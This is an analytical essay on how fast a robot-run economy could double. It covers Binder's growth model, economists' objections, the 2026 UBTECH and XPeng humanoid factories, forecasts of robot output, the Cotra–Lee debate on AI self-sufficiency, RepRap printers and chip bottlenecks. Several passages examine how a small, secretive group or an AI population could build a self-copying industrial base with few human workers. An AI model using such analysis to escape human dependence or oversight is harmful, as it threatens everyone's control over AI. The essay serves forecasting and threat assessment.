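This model measures time from the point when AI and robots can do all the work and investors respond at once. In practice, a slower period would probably come first. Binder expects investors to bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive for a while and factories might even hire more people. But industry may start automating before AI can do everything, which would save time later.

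### Changing how things are made

The estimates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods and only replaces its workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops that assumption but still allows only methods that exist or have existed. Binder's central estimate is then a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

He considers four changes. An economy without human workers needs no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. It could bring average plants up to the standard of the best. It could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year and will be a billion times larger by the time the machine fails. And it could use more labour and less machinery, since robots would make labour cheap.

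Binder is most confident about removing the offices and cabs, which raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year at emergency use. All four changes together raise it to between 1.28 and 1.41. The upper figure depends on how much lighter and less durable each kind of equipment could be. Binder got those limits from the AI model Claude, and no measurements support them.

Old industrial statistics indicate that, with free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Since 1947, manufacturers have mostly saved labour by buying more machinery, which makes sense when workers are expensive but leaves more machinery to copy. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a modern one with five. If robots are cheap, the old mill may be the better choice because it ties up less capital for each tonne of steel.

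Binder therefore uses a computer to choose the best method for each product from five different years, where the products are similar enough to compare. Combined with the changes that don't overlap with this one, this gives growth of 1.69 to 1.84 a year, or a doubling in under five months. This estimate is more speculative than it sounds, because machine tools, unlike steel, changed substantially between 1947 and 2017, and the fastest results include many products that he can compare only by their inflation-adjusted prices.

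Lags slow growth more at these speeds. If every machine in the two-industry example worked twice as fast, growth would more than double, from 0.7 to 1.5 a year. With a six-month wait for each machine, the same speedup would raise growth only from 0.52 to 0.91. Binder keeps the lags short by assuming that robot crews build at the fastest speeds anyone has demonstrated and that AI removes all the time spent on regulation. AI could prepare permit applications faster, but officials would still have to grant the permits, so this part of the estimate depends on what governments decide.

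### A cruder estimate, and a faster one

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar base the yearly doubling on two rough estimates of their own. The agreement between such different methods and Binder's tables is reassuring, though all of them assume that machines can do the work.

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. They argue that AI could first multiply physical output by ten within a few years by directing human workers. Robots then replace the workers and start to copy themselves. Much later, very small machines might copy themselves far faster.

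The tenfold increase is hard to reconcile with Binder's model, in which energy output takes 4.9 years to grow eightfold even with robots doing all the work, plants running around the clock and no construction lags. Davidson and Hadshar get more growth from a limited number of human workers, which is possible only if AI finds much better ways to use those workers and the existing plant. Binder excludes this possibility by holding methods fixed.

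They also expect growth to speed up after one to five doublings, as technology improves. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and each improvement halves the doubling time. Ten doublings would take just under two years if an improvement came after every doubling, seven and a half years if one came after every five, and ten years with no improvement. Binder's third study suggests that industry could get some of this speedup from methods it already knows, but he doubts that those methods can cut the doubling time much below four months.

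### Why many economists expect slow growth

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American GDP over ten years. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts this with predictions that world output could grow by more than 30 per cent a year. The estimates differ partly because they answer different questions. Binder objects that the low estimate in effect assumes AI will never improve on its 2023 abilities, and by August 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's figure is therefore a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

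Other objections would apply even to much stronger AI. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, describe economists who doubt that growth would change dramatically once AI could do most cognitive work. One reason is that bottlenecks could hold everything else back, a risk the economist Chad Jones discussed in a talk for the Hoover Institution's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. A related idea is cost disease. As manufactured goods become cheap, people spend more of their income on services that have not become cheaper, such as childcare, and those services pull down the average growth rate.

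Binder replies that childcare may well become expensive, but robot steel mills don't need it. He counts physical output instead of GDP, partly because GDP weights goods by their prices, which would change enormously. The economist Phil Trammell likewise warns, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, against treating real GDP as a quantity of something. GDP could therefore grow at a fairly modest rate while the number of factories doubled every year. An economist interested in living standards might reasonably call that slow growth, but a general concerned with how many drones an enemy has would not.

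Bottlenecks inside industry are a more serious problem for Binder, because they would limit steel and machines as well as GDP. Trammell points out that an obstacle missing from a model could make growth slower than the model predicts, but if that obstacle has been holding the economy back all along, removing it could also make growth faster than predicted.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* also argues that rich countries already find it hard to keep growing at 3 per cent a year, and that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's GDP. Binder answers the first point well, since an economy that can manufacture its workers doesn't need a steady supply of new ideas to keep growing. His answer on resources is less complete. A thirtyfold increase is about five doublings, but his estimates for metals stop at a tenfold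 increase. Beyond that he relies on substitutes and better technology, which may well arrive but are not in his tables.

It is also unclear who would want so much output. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that owners might be competing to build weapons or remake the world to suit an ideology, and so would not need customers. The first commenter considered this a special case rather than a normal extension of today's economy. The objection about demand seems right for most companies, which would stop building car factories when they ran out of buyers, but it is weak for a group seeking power, which would want the factories and weapons for itself.

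None of these replies shows that full automation will happen. Binder says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't, and he accepts that they may be right. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

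### Why the model cannot give the size of a seed

In the two-industry example, an economy of two machines grows as fast as one of 100. The equations give the same growth rate for a hundredth of a machine in each industry, even though a hundredth of a machine can't make anything. Binder's model has the same property, which economists call constant returns to scale. In that model, a copy of the American economy at one-thousandth of its size, with $34 billion worth of buildings and equipment, would double as quickly as the original. But the country has only one or two of some kinds of plant, and the copy would have a thousandth of each. Real plants have minimum sizes, as NASA's acid plants did, and the tables do not show those minimums.

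Binder notes that his estimate leaves out the savings from producing in larger volumes. This makes it more cautious for a national economy, since a bigger economy could make things more cheaply, but too optimistic for a small group, whose first plants would be either too small to be efficient or too large to keep busy.

Averages may hide other obstacles. The records of buildings and equipment divide industries into only about 70 groups, so Binder gives each of his 398 industries the average for its group. A chip plant therefore appears to need no more equipment per dollar of output than other electronics factories. Binder told commenters that he doubted chips would hold growth back, but that he might be missing the problem because it was hidden inside a larger industry.

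He also assumes the economy has no imports or exports. That is a reasonable simplification for the United States, which could probably make most of what it now imports, given time. But a small group would have to buy nearly everything at first, so its growth would depend on prices and on whether anyone would sell to it.

A group that bought its equipment in the right proportions could avoid the slow first doubling that the United States would face. Binder says his maximum growth rate holds for an economy built from scratch as well as for one that develops out of an existing economy. The group would need mostly construction equipment, metalworking plant and machine tools. Binder says machine tools would be in short supply as soon as other investors had the same idea.

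## The UBTECH and XPeng robot factories

Binder's growth rates apply to an economy in which robots can do all the work. Two Chinese factories that opened in September 2026 give some idea of how much robots now do in making other robots. UBTECH, a maker of humanoid robots, advertises its plant in Liuzhou as a place where robots build robots. XPeng, an electric-car maker, has built a largely automated line for its humanoid, IRON. Both plants automate part of final assembly. Most of the parts come from suppliers, and other industries provide the machines, buildings and power.

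### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

The Liuzhou plant started production on 12 September. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 industrial humanoids a year and its speed as one robot every ten minutes. The plant covers 14,000 square metres, about the area of two football pitches.

The robots that work there mostly move things. Gasgoo, a Chinese motor-industry news service, reports in *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) that two models of UBTECH's Cruzr robot stack and unstack pallets, load materials and carry them around the plant, alongside human staff. For final assembly, People's Daily's *Des robots qui construisent des robots* (2026) lists collaborative robot arms, assisted manipulators, driverless carts and worktables that rotate 360 degrees. Collaborative arms are meant to share a workspace with people,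 and an assisted manipulator usually supports a heavy part while a worker guides it, so people probably still do much of the fitting and wiring. UBTECH did not announce how many people work there, but the American company Agility Robotics plans a staff of 500 at RoboFab, a factory with the same target of 10,000 humanoids a year.

UBTECH planned the plant with the German company Siemens and tested the layout on a virtual copy of the workshop. A control program schedules the work and records the parts, assembly settings and test results for every robot. A second plant could reuse much of this, so it should take less debugging than the first. Each finished robot goes through more than four hours of tests. If the plant finishes one robot every ten minutes, at least 24 must be being tested at any moment.

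UBTECH's figures imply that the plant needs only about one shift a day to reach its stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year. At one robot every ten minutes, that takes about 1,670 hours, and one eight-hour shift, five days a week, comes to about 2,000 hours a year. Running around the clock at the same pace, the plant would make more than 50,000 robots a year without a new building. It would need five times as many parts, and people or robots to staff the extra hours.

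Capacity is also a poor guide to output. UBTECH has not announced how many robots the plant has made, and the best evidence of demand is what the whole company sold before the plant opened. Gasgoo reports that UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but only 921 were full-size. Those 921 brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan (roughly $90,000) each, which is three times what Binder assumes a robot will cost. UBTECH would have to sell full-size robots more than five times as fast to keep the plant busy for even one shift.

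UBTECH has said little about its suppliers, but its vice-president, Pang Jianxin, told People's Daily that mass-producing complex components without China's supply chain would be extremely difficult unless a company gave up its cost advantage altogether. The only work UBTECH describes at Liuzhou is handling, assembly, testing and storage, though it may make some components at other sites.

### XPeng's line for IRON

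On 8 September, the first IRON humanoid robot from XPeng's new line in Guangzhou walked off it without help. XPENG (2026) says that more than 80 per cent of the line's core processes are automated. That would be a real advance, since the industry has so far relied on small batches and partly manual assembly, according to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026). But XPeng did not say which processes it was counting. It also gave no capacity, cycle time or yield (the share of robots that pass inspection), as humanoid.guide's *XPeng commissions production line for IRON humanoid robot* points out. If the remaining processes include slow jobs such as routing cables, those jobs could still take most of the labour.

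Two later capacity figures are hard to reconcile. XPeng set a target of more than 1,000 robots a month at a car launch on 17 September, according to the technology site 快科技's *全球第一条！小鹏人形机器人自动化产线启用* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* that the line should finish one robot every two and a half minutes at full capacity. At that speed, 1,000 robots would take about 42 hours, or one working week. Either XPeng expects the line to stand idle for most of the month, or two and a half minutes is a distant goal. The monthly target is the safer figure, because Faisal's appeared on a small news site.

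Output so far is tiny. In September XPeng still planned to begin mass production by the end of 2026. Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026) reported that the first unit had passed production validation by late November and that mass production would start in January. Eight IRON robots greeted visitors at the Guangzhou motor show, also in late November, according to ifanr's *小鹏集团亮相2026广州车展* (2026). In *小鹏造机器人，没有订单也可以先量产*, the business journalist 宋 (2026) found no published figure for orders from outside the company and warned that readers tend to confuse mass production, robots leaving the line and robots shipped to customers.

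IRON depends heavily on the car industry. More than 85 per cent of its supply chain can overlap with that of XPeng's cars, according to DoNews' *9527号IRON，为什么是何小鹏写给小鹏机器人的"逆袭宣言* (2026), an admiring article that may be repeating the company's own figure. This helps XPeng grow quickly, because suppliers that already make car parts in volume can make robot parts too. A newcomer without a car business would have to find those suppliers. Nearly 10,000 people from XPeng's car division have supported the robot's development, and the company is spending almost 3 billion yuan on it this year.

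IRON robots will not be building more IRON robots soon. Their first jobs are to guide visitors and help customers in XPeng's showrooms. RoboHorizon's *XPeng's IRON Robot* (2025) reported that XPeng had tried humanoids on industrial tasks such as tightening screws and found that they did not pay, because dexterous hands cost too much and wear out. A year later XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, still said the hands were at an early stage. So the automation on the line is presumably ordinary industrial machinery.

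### How much of the loop they close

The NASA team's first test for a self-copying machine was whether a robot could assemble a copy of itself from ready-made parts. Neither UBTECH nor XPeng has passed that test. At UBTECH's Liuzhou factory, humanoids carry the parts, while people and other machines assemble them. XPeng uses its humanoid, IRON, to sell cars.

Passing that test would still leave most of the loop open. If robots took over every job at Liuzhou tomorrow, UBTECH would save the wages of its assembly staff, but each robot would need just as many motors, gearboxes and chips, so doubling output would mean doubling the orders for them. A second plant would need builders, machine tools and a power connection, none of which the first plant produces.

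The rest of the loop may be more automated than these two plants suggest, because robot arms already work in many of the factories that make parts. Chinese factories made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5 per cent more than a year earlier, according to official statistics reported by People's Daily. Most of these robots repeat one task in one place, and people have to bring them work and fix them when they stop. Still, they probably matter more to the speed of industry at present than humanoids.

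### How fast robot output could grow

In their April 2026 study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type the world made in 2025 and how quickly annual output had been doubling since 2022.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of output |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
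| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The number of humanoids is growing fastest, but Denain and Rivière put little trust in that trend because it starts from a few hundred machines, and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because companies already use them for inspection and security. The trend for robot arms may understate their growth. The Chinese figures for 2026 would mean a doubling in under three years, but they must cover more kinds of machine than Epoch's, because seven months of Chinese output already exceeds Epoch's estimate for the whole world in 2025.

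Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and money was no obstacle. They compare how much output of earlier products grew each year before and after demand for them jumped. The last column shows growth after the jump divided by growth before it.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
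| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 as typical, a range that excludes rubber and drones. If robots followed the same pattern, the output of arms, drones and wheeled robots would double every 10 to 16 months, and that of four-legged robots every five to eight months. These rates are close to Binder's 14 months for a whole economy, but a single industry can grow this fast more easily because it can draw workers, metal and machine tools from other industries.

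Parts would set the first limit. Each humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, which carry the load in joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. This estimate is generous in assuming that every reducer goes into a humanoid, since other industries need them too. More elaborate hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot and lower the limit further, but some designs use no reducers.

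The ceiling should also rise, because Chinese firms are investing heavily and reducers, though they must be accurate to within micrometres, don't need the clean rooms that chips require. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand. If demand does jump, they think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is plausible. Other parts would run short soon afterwards. The present supply of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of roller screws would be enough for 1.5 million.

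If the jump in demand came at the end of 2027, growth at historical rates would take humanoid output to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030. An estimate based on factories and reducers is lower, because much of 2028 would go into building plants. Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, and think anything above 15 million would take unusual luck. Their central estimate for four-legged robots is 8 to 15 million. Drones could reach 100 to 200 million a year without meeting a hard limit, partly because people can start making them in ordinary workshops. A group that wants weapons could therefore have large numbers of drones long before it had a robot workforce.

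Their estimate of labour is less reliable. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. The estimate for running them is based on battery and car plants. If the new factories employed as many people per square metre as RoboFab plans to, they would need nearly 800,000. The true figure is probably lower, because large plants usually need fewer workers per unit produced, but nobody has run a humanoid factory at that scale.

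All these estimates leave out robots building robots. If the lower range for labour is right, this omission matters little for final assembly, because a large country can find 120,000 workers. Robots would make more difference by building factories faster and helping suppliers make more parts. For a small group trying to keep its plans secret, even a workforce the size of RoboFab's 500 would be a risk, because any of the workers could reveal them.

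### Speed, hands and repair

Evidence from late 2026 is mixed on whether robots work well enough to take over those jobs. BMW has tried a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI at its South Carolina plant, using it to move components from containers into trolleys. BMW's vice-president for logistics said in August that such robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. In the same article, Ben Armstrong, who studies industry at MIT, argued that simpler machines can do many of these repetitive jobs more cheaply.

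A slow robot can still be worth having if it works long hours. IRON runs for an hour and a half on a 20-minute charge, so it could work nearly 20 hours a day. In a week, it would work as many hours as about three and a half full-time workers, slightly fewer than the four Binder assumes. At half a person's speed, it would replace fewer than two. These figures assume it never breaks down. DoNews' *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体* (2026) lists what buyers will need to know: how often robots complete a task, how long they run without a fault, how often a person has to take over and what they cost to maintain.

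These questions recur in the debate between Cotra and Lee about when AI could do without human workers altogether. Cotra defines the milestone as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In early 2026 she thought this might happen within five years and would more likely than not happen within ten. Lee sees a less than 10 per cent chance of it happening within 20 years. His middle estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

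Hands are one reason for the gap. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for robots because it is a matter of physics, while picking something up without crushing it is difficult because it takes exactly the right force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers can't collect the data to train a robot on touch because they lack sensors that record what a human hand feels. She added the usual reply, that robots could use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lidar. IRON has more than 1,500 touch-sensitive points and 21 independent movements in each hand, yet its maker still plans to give it stable, repetitive tasks. Its hardware has therefore improved faster than its manual skill, which fits Cotra's view that the AI is the main limit. Cotra would want to know whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the remaining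 problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows.

Repair limits how many robots can be at work at once. If factories make a fixed number each year, the working fleet can't grow beyond

largest fleet = robots made per year × average working life in years

At Epoch's ceiling of 500,000 humanoids a year, the fleet would level off at five million if each robot lasted ten years, or one million if each lasted two. Lee's example was a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. If nobody repaired such robots, the fleet would never reach 10,000. In practice somebody would replace the motor, but then the base would also have to supply the spare motors and the repair work. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and that a cut finger heals, and doubts that engineers know how to make anything similar from steel and plastic.

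Lee also expects that for most jobs it will stay cheaper to bolt a simple robot to the floor and hire a person to carry parts to it. At Liuzhou, however, UBTECH's humanoids do some of the carrying. This counts only a little against his forecast, because moving pallets is among the easiest kinds of carrying and UBTECH has an obvious reason to use its own robots whether or not they save money.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

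Lee says that specialists carry much of the know-how for chip-making, often called tacit knowledge, in their heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on it, but that depends on how profitable it is. AI developers already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and new plants in other countries struggle to find trained staff.

Lee wonders how large the profit would be. If labor is not what limits a chip plant's output, replacing workers would save some wages but would not produce many more chips. He concedes that the main obstacle to building plants in America may be the difficulty of moving Taiwanese expertise there. If so, capturing that expertise would be very valuable, but well-funded companies would already have tried to move it between groups of willing people and found it hard.

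Robot factories have a milder version of the same problem. He Xiaopeng said that XPeng had to build its lines from scratch, with no example to follow. XPeng now has experience that a competitor lacks. UBTECH records assembly settings and test results, which turns part of such experience into data that a second factory or an AI could use. The records are less likely to include what a technician does when a joint starts to make an odd noise.

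Some of this knowledge also comes from companies working together. Denain and Rivière attribute the rise of Chinese reducer makers partly to suppliers, robot assemblers and customers sharing the same industrial districts, where they can improve a design together much faster than Japanese firms spread over long distances. A group that built its factory far from such a district could buy the same machines and still make worse reducers for years. A very capable AI might shorten that time by experimenting efficiently, as Cotra expects, but it would still have to wait for each trial part to be cut, fitted and worn out.

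### How many people would still be needed

Cotra thinks several weaker milestones matter more for policy than complete independence from humans. One is an AI population that needs only a thousand people, who do unskilled physical work while wearing cameras and earpieces so the AI can direct them. Lee agrees that AI could run a society through such workers a decade or more before robots could replace them, although he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this would take far more than a thousand workers, probably tens of millions.

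The difference between them lies in the last per cent of the work. If 30 million people keep today's AI running, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, automating 99 per cent of their work would leave jobs for 300,000. Getting down to 3,000 would require automating 99.99 per cent. Lee cites self-driving cars as a warning about that step. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's driverless-taxi software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and it proved very hard to predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 per cent.

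The remaining jobs would also be scattered. Lee mentions people who climb telephone poles to replace cables or crawl under buildings to connect them, and a mine in Chile that needs someone on site. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots would learn many such tasks at about the same time, as language models learned coding, conversation and essay-writing together. She expects the AI industry to adopt new abilities within a couple of years, because its companies are keen to automate and face few rules that would slow them down. Such fast adoption seems more likely for chip plants and data centres than for mines and power lines, which have owners outside the AI industry and equipment that lasts for decades.

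Lee would change his mind if humanoids spread quickly and became cheap and easy to repair, even if they were not very good. Cotra would track the number of people still needed at each stage, from power stations to TSMC's chip plants. Her count is more useful for a small group, and it would have to include the staff of every supplier the group could not replace.

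## The RepRap printer and simpler robots

UBTECH and XPeng buy most of the parts for their robots. Adrian Bowyer, an engineer at Bath University in England, instead wanted a 3D printer that could make the parts for another printer. His RepRap, whose design is free, first did this in 2008, though how much of the second machine it made depends on how you count.

### Thirteen per cent or forty-eight

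A RepRap melts plastic filament and lays it down in thin layers. *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* (Sells, 2009) describes the first model, Darwin, which took about 100 hours to print the plastic parts for a copy. A volunteer then spent about 20 hours assembling the copy, and the machine cost about £300. The copy worked as well as its parent, and the first thing it printed was a part for itself.

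*RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) reports that Darwin printed 48 per cent of its own parts, excluding nuts, bolts and washers, or 13 per cent including them. Sells thought it fair to exclude them because glue could replace most of them. But he also counted each motor and each circuit board as one part, however many chips the board carried. Counting every chip and resistor would have lowered both figures.

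Printed parts made up a smaller share of the machine by weight than by number. Darwin weighed 14 kilograms and contained 1.2 litres of printed plastic, which would weigh about 1.5 kilograms, or a tenth of the machine. The next model, Mendel, contained nearly as much plastic but weighed only 7 kilograms, so its printed share by weight was almost a fifth. Its printed share by number of parts was still 48 per cent.

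A later design, the RepRap Snappy, set a record in 2015 by printing 86 of its 110 pieces, or 78 per cent, according to Guinness World Records' *Most 3D-printed 3D printer*. Some of this was real progress, because printed gears and toothed bars replaced belts and bearings. But building the frame from small printed pieces that snap together also raised the share. If the designer had merged the 86 printed pieces into 43 larger ones, the share would have fallen to 64 per cent, and the owner would still have had to buy the same 24 pieces. 3D Printing Industry reported that the parts to buy for one version were motors, electronics, metal rods, a glass plate and a bearing.

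Materials were the main reason Darwin couldn't print these parts. Its print head slid along smooth metal rods, and threaded rods raised and lowered its platform. The printer wasn't accurate enough to make the smooth rods, and its plastic was too soft for the threaded ones. Motors need magnets and wire. The nozzle has to stay solid at temperatures that melt the plastic, so it was made of brass.

Sells expected the share to reach 67 per cent after about a year of redesign, and 94 per cent after roughly two more years, once the printer could also lay down resin, flexible plastic and metal alloy. The last 6 per cent would include the chips, motors, cable and heating wire. Making these would take a wire mill, a magnet factory and a chip plant, which together need far more equipment than the printer that made the other 94 per cent.

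RepRaps still multiplied quickly. Jones and colleagues estimate that their number grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later, doubling about every three months. They could not tell how many were true copies, since some owners used commercial printers or bought kits of parts. The designers chose outside parts that were cheap and easy to find, and relied on people to assemble the machines. A machine that makes an eighth of its own parts can therefore spread fast, as long as the rest are easy to buy.

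### A robot with plastic gears

RepRap's designers also avoided processes their machine could never copy. They rejected any printing method that needed a laser, and they chose printing over cutting partly because cutting machines need massive cast bases. A robot maker could make similar choices. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (Chi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows what is currently possible with printed plastic and parts sold online. Its robot is 0.8 metres tall, weighs 16 kilograms, can walk, and costs $4,312 in parts.

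Its reducers are plastic. In the larger of its two joint designs, all the printed parts together cost $4, while the motor costs $129. Printing therefore removes the component that Denain and Rivière expect to run short first, but at a cost in size and accuracy. The width a gear needs is roughly

width = 2 × force on the tooth × shape factor ÷ (strength of material × tooth size)

where the 2 is a safety margin. Kapa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BiPathCPG*, use this formula to size printed gears. A material one-fifth as strong needs gears five times as wide, which makes the whole joint wider and heavier. They recovered some of the loss by adding idle gears that share the load. Their joint came out 25 grams lighter and 1.7 times as stiff as an ordinary printed one of the same type, and it could briefly exert 36 newton-metres, enough to hold about 7 kilograms at the end of a weightless half-metre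 arm.

Printed gears also fit loosely. *COMPAct* (2025) measured how far two printed gearboxes could turn before their teeth engaged, and found 0.59 degrees of play in the simpler one and 2.6 degrees in the more complicated one. At the end of a half-metre arm, that is a wobble of 5 or 23 millimetres. A robot with the looser gearbox could carry boxes but would struggle to put a screw in a hole. If a factory needed tighter gears, a machine shop could cut them from metal, though the work is demanding.

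Motors are harder because most robot motors use rare-earth magnets, and the versions that withstand heat contain dysprosium, which comes mainly from southern China and Myanmar. Ferrite, a cheap ceramic made largely from iron oxide, can replace them, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts its energy product, a measure of the magnetic energy a magnet can supply for its size, at about a tenth of theirs. Energy product rises with the square of the field, so a ferrite magnet's field is about a third as strong, and a motor of the same size and current would produce about a third of the force. Winding motors with aluminium instead of copper makes them about 1.3 times as large and heavy. An arm bolted to the floor can tolerate this, but it is a bigger problem for a walking robot, whose hips have to carry the heavier motors in its knees.

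Robots also need sensors to tell where their joints are and how hard they are pushing. The Berkeley robot uses a $3 position sensor in each joint. Instead of buying torque sensors, a maker can estimate force from the current in the motor, but friction in the gears makes the estimate less accurate. *COMPAct* found extra friction in printed gearboxes because the parts are imprecise. A modest factory could make its own position sensors from a strip of resistive material and a sliding contact, as in old volume knobs. These wear out and give noisier readings than the $3 sensor, but that sensor is a chip, which the factory would have to buy.

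Printed parts make up about 6 per cent of the robot's cost and motors make up 53 per cent, based on adding up Chi and colleagues' parts list. A factory that wound its own motors would therefore be much more independent than one that printed every bracket.

### What a robot has to compute for itself

The Berkeley robot has modest electronics, with a motor driver and a position sensor in each of its 22 joints and a $129 mini PC in the torso to run the walking software. The PC exchanges data with the joints every 4 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre can travel about 400 kilometres and back in that time, but that leaves no time for computing, so the computer that controls balance has to be in the robot or close by.

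Recognising objects and planning a job can tolerate longer delays, and they need far more computing. Binder therefore puts the robots' "brains" in data centres. This lets robots use simpler chips and smaller batteries, but a broken connection can stop a whole factory. If the group rents the computing, the data centre's owner can also stop the factory.

The alternative is to make the AI chips as well, probably with an older process, which would use more electricity. Binder's figures are for a modern server that performs 30 petaflops (30 million billion calculations a second) and draws about 12 kilowatts. He takes one petaflop as roughly equal to a human brain, so each robot needs about 400 watts for computing, compared with about 1,000 watts for its body. If older chips use ten times as much electricity for the same work, computing takes 4,000 watts per robot, and the total rises from 1.4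 to 5 kilowatts. If the robot carried its computer on board, a battery that lasted 90 minutes with modern chips would last 25 minutes with the older ones. In a data centre, the computing for a million robots would draw 4 gigawatts, about the output of four large nuclear reactors, instead of 0.4.

The factor of ten is only an illustration, since the real penalty depends on how old the process is and how well the chip suits AI. The penalty applies almost entirely to the chips that run the robot's AI, because motor drivers and position sensors do so little computing that chips made with older processes suit them well.

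### A plant for older chips

A chip plant builds circuits on discs of very pure silicon. Machines coat a disc with light-sensitive resin, project a pattern onto it, etch along the pattern and add other materials, then repeat the cycle many times. The plant needs lithography machines to project the patterns, as well as furnaces, etching machines, ion implanters and measuring instruments, nearly all of them in clean rooms. It also needs acids, gases, resins and water much purer than most industries use. Even for chips made with older processes, a new commercial plant typically costs billions of dollars and takes two years or more to build, and then needs months of adjustment before most of its chips work. A small plant for simple chips could be much cheaper, but it would need many of the same kinds of machines and chemicals.

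So the group would have to copy the plant's suppliers as well as the plant. The essay *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* accepts that AI could do the engineering 100 to 1,000 times faster and train technicians quickly. It argues that physical limits would remain, starting with the supply of lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML makes about 65 of the most advanced ones a year and takes 12 to 18 months to deliver one. The argument is strong for the newest AI chips but weaker for mature-node chips, which don't need those machines. The essay also assumes there are no humanoid robots to help build more of them.

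Metzger and colleagues are much more hopeful. They expect robots eventually to build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people build them on Earth, and they point out that one chip plant could supply every other site. Chips are easy to ship, so a group would never need a second plant until it outgrew the first, which makes the plant's minimum size less of a problem. But they are assuming a few more decades of progress in robotics.

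### Would chips stop the doubling?

In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one commenter thought chip production could plausibly be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment a growing economy needs, and that an economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the chip industry further in advance. The commenter wasn't persuaded, arguing that a small share of cost doesn't help if money can't speed up a very complex industry, and that the shortage might arrive at the fourth doubling instead of the first.

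Binder's tables partly support the commenter. Electronics makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but 6.4 per cent in his fastest-growing economy, so it would have to grow much faster than the rest of industry at first. Binder is probably right about simple chips, which many plants can make, but the commenter's worry seems better founded for AI chips.

A stockpile of chips could postpone the problem. Each doubling needs twice as many chips as the last, so a stockpile with 15 times as many chips as the seed contains covers four doublings, and one with 1,023 times as many covers ten. A national economy can't stockpile enough, because even one doubling would take as many chips as all its machines already contain. During the shortage that followed the pandemic, American companies held about five days' supply. A small group starts with so few machines that it could buy enough chips for several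 doublings.

The table shows the cost for a seed of 1,000 robots, assuming that each robot carries about $730 worth of electronics, as the Berkeley robot does, and that every 30 robots share one of Binder's $275,000 servers.

| Doublings | Robots added | Electronics in the robots | AI servers | Cost of servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31,000 | $23 million | 1,033 | $284 million |
| 10 | 1,023,000 | $750 million | 34,100 | $9.4 billion |
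| 15 | 32,767,000 | $24 billion | 1,092,000 | $300 billion |

These figures leave out spares and the chips in machine tools, vehicles and power equipment, and a stronger robot would need more expensive motor drivers. Even so, the chips in the robots' bodies look affordable for a rich company through ten doublings. The servers cost more than twelve times as much and are too bulky to count as a light import. Suppliers would also remember anyone who ordered 34,000 of them.

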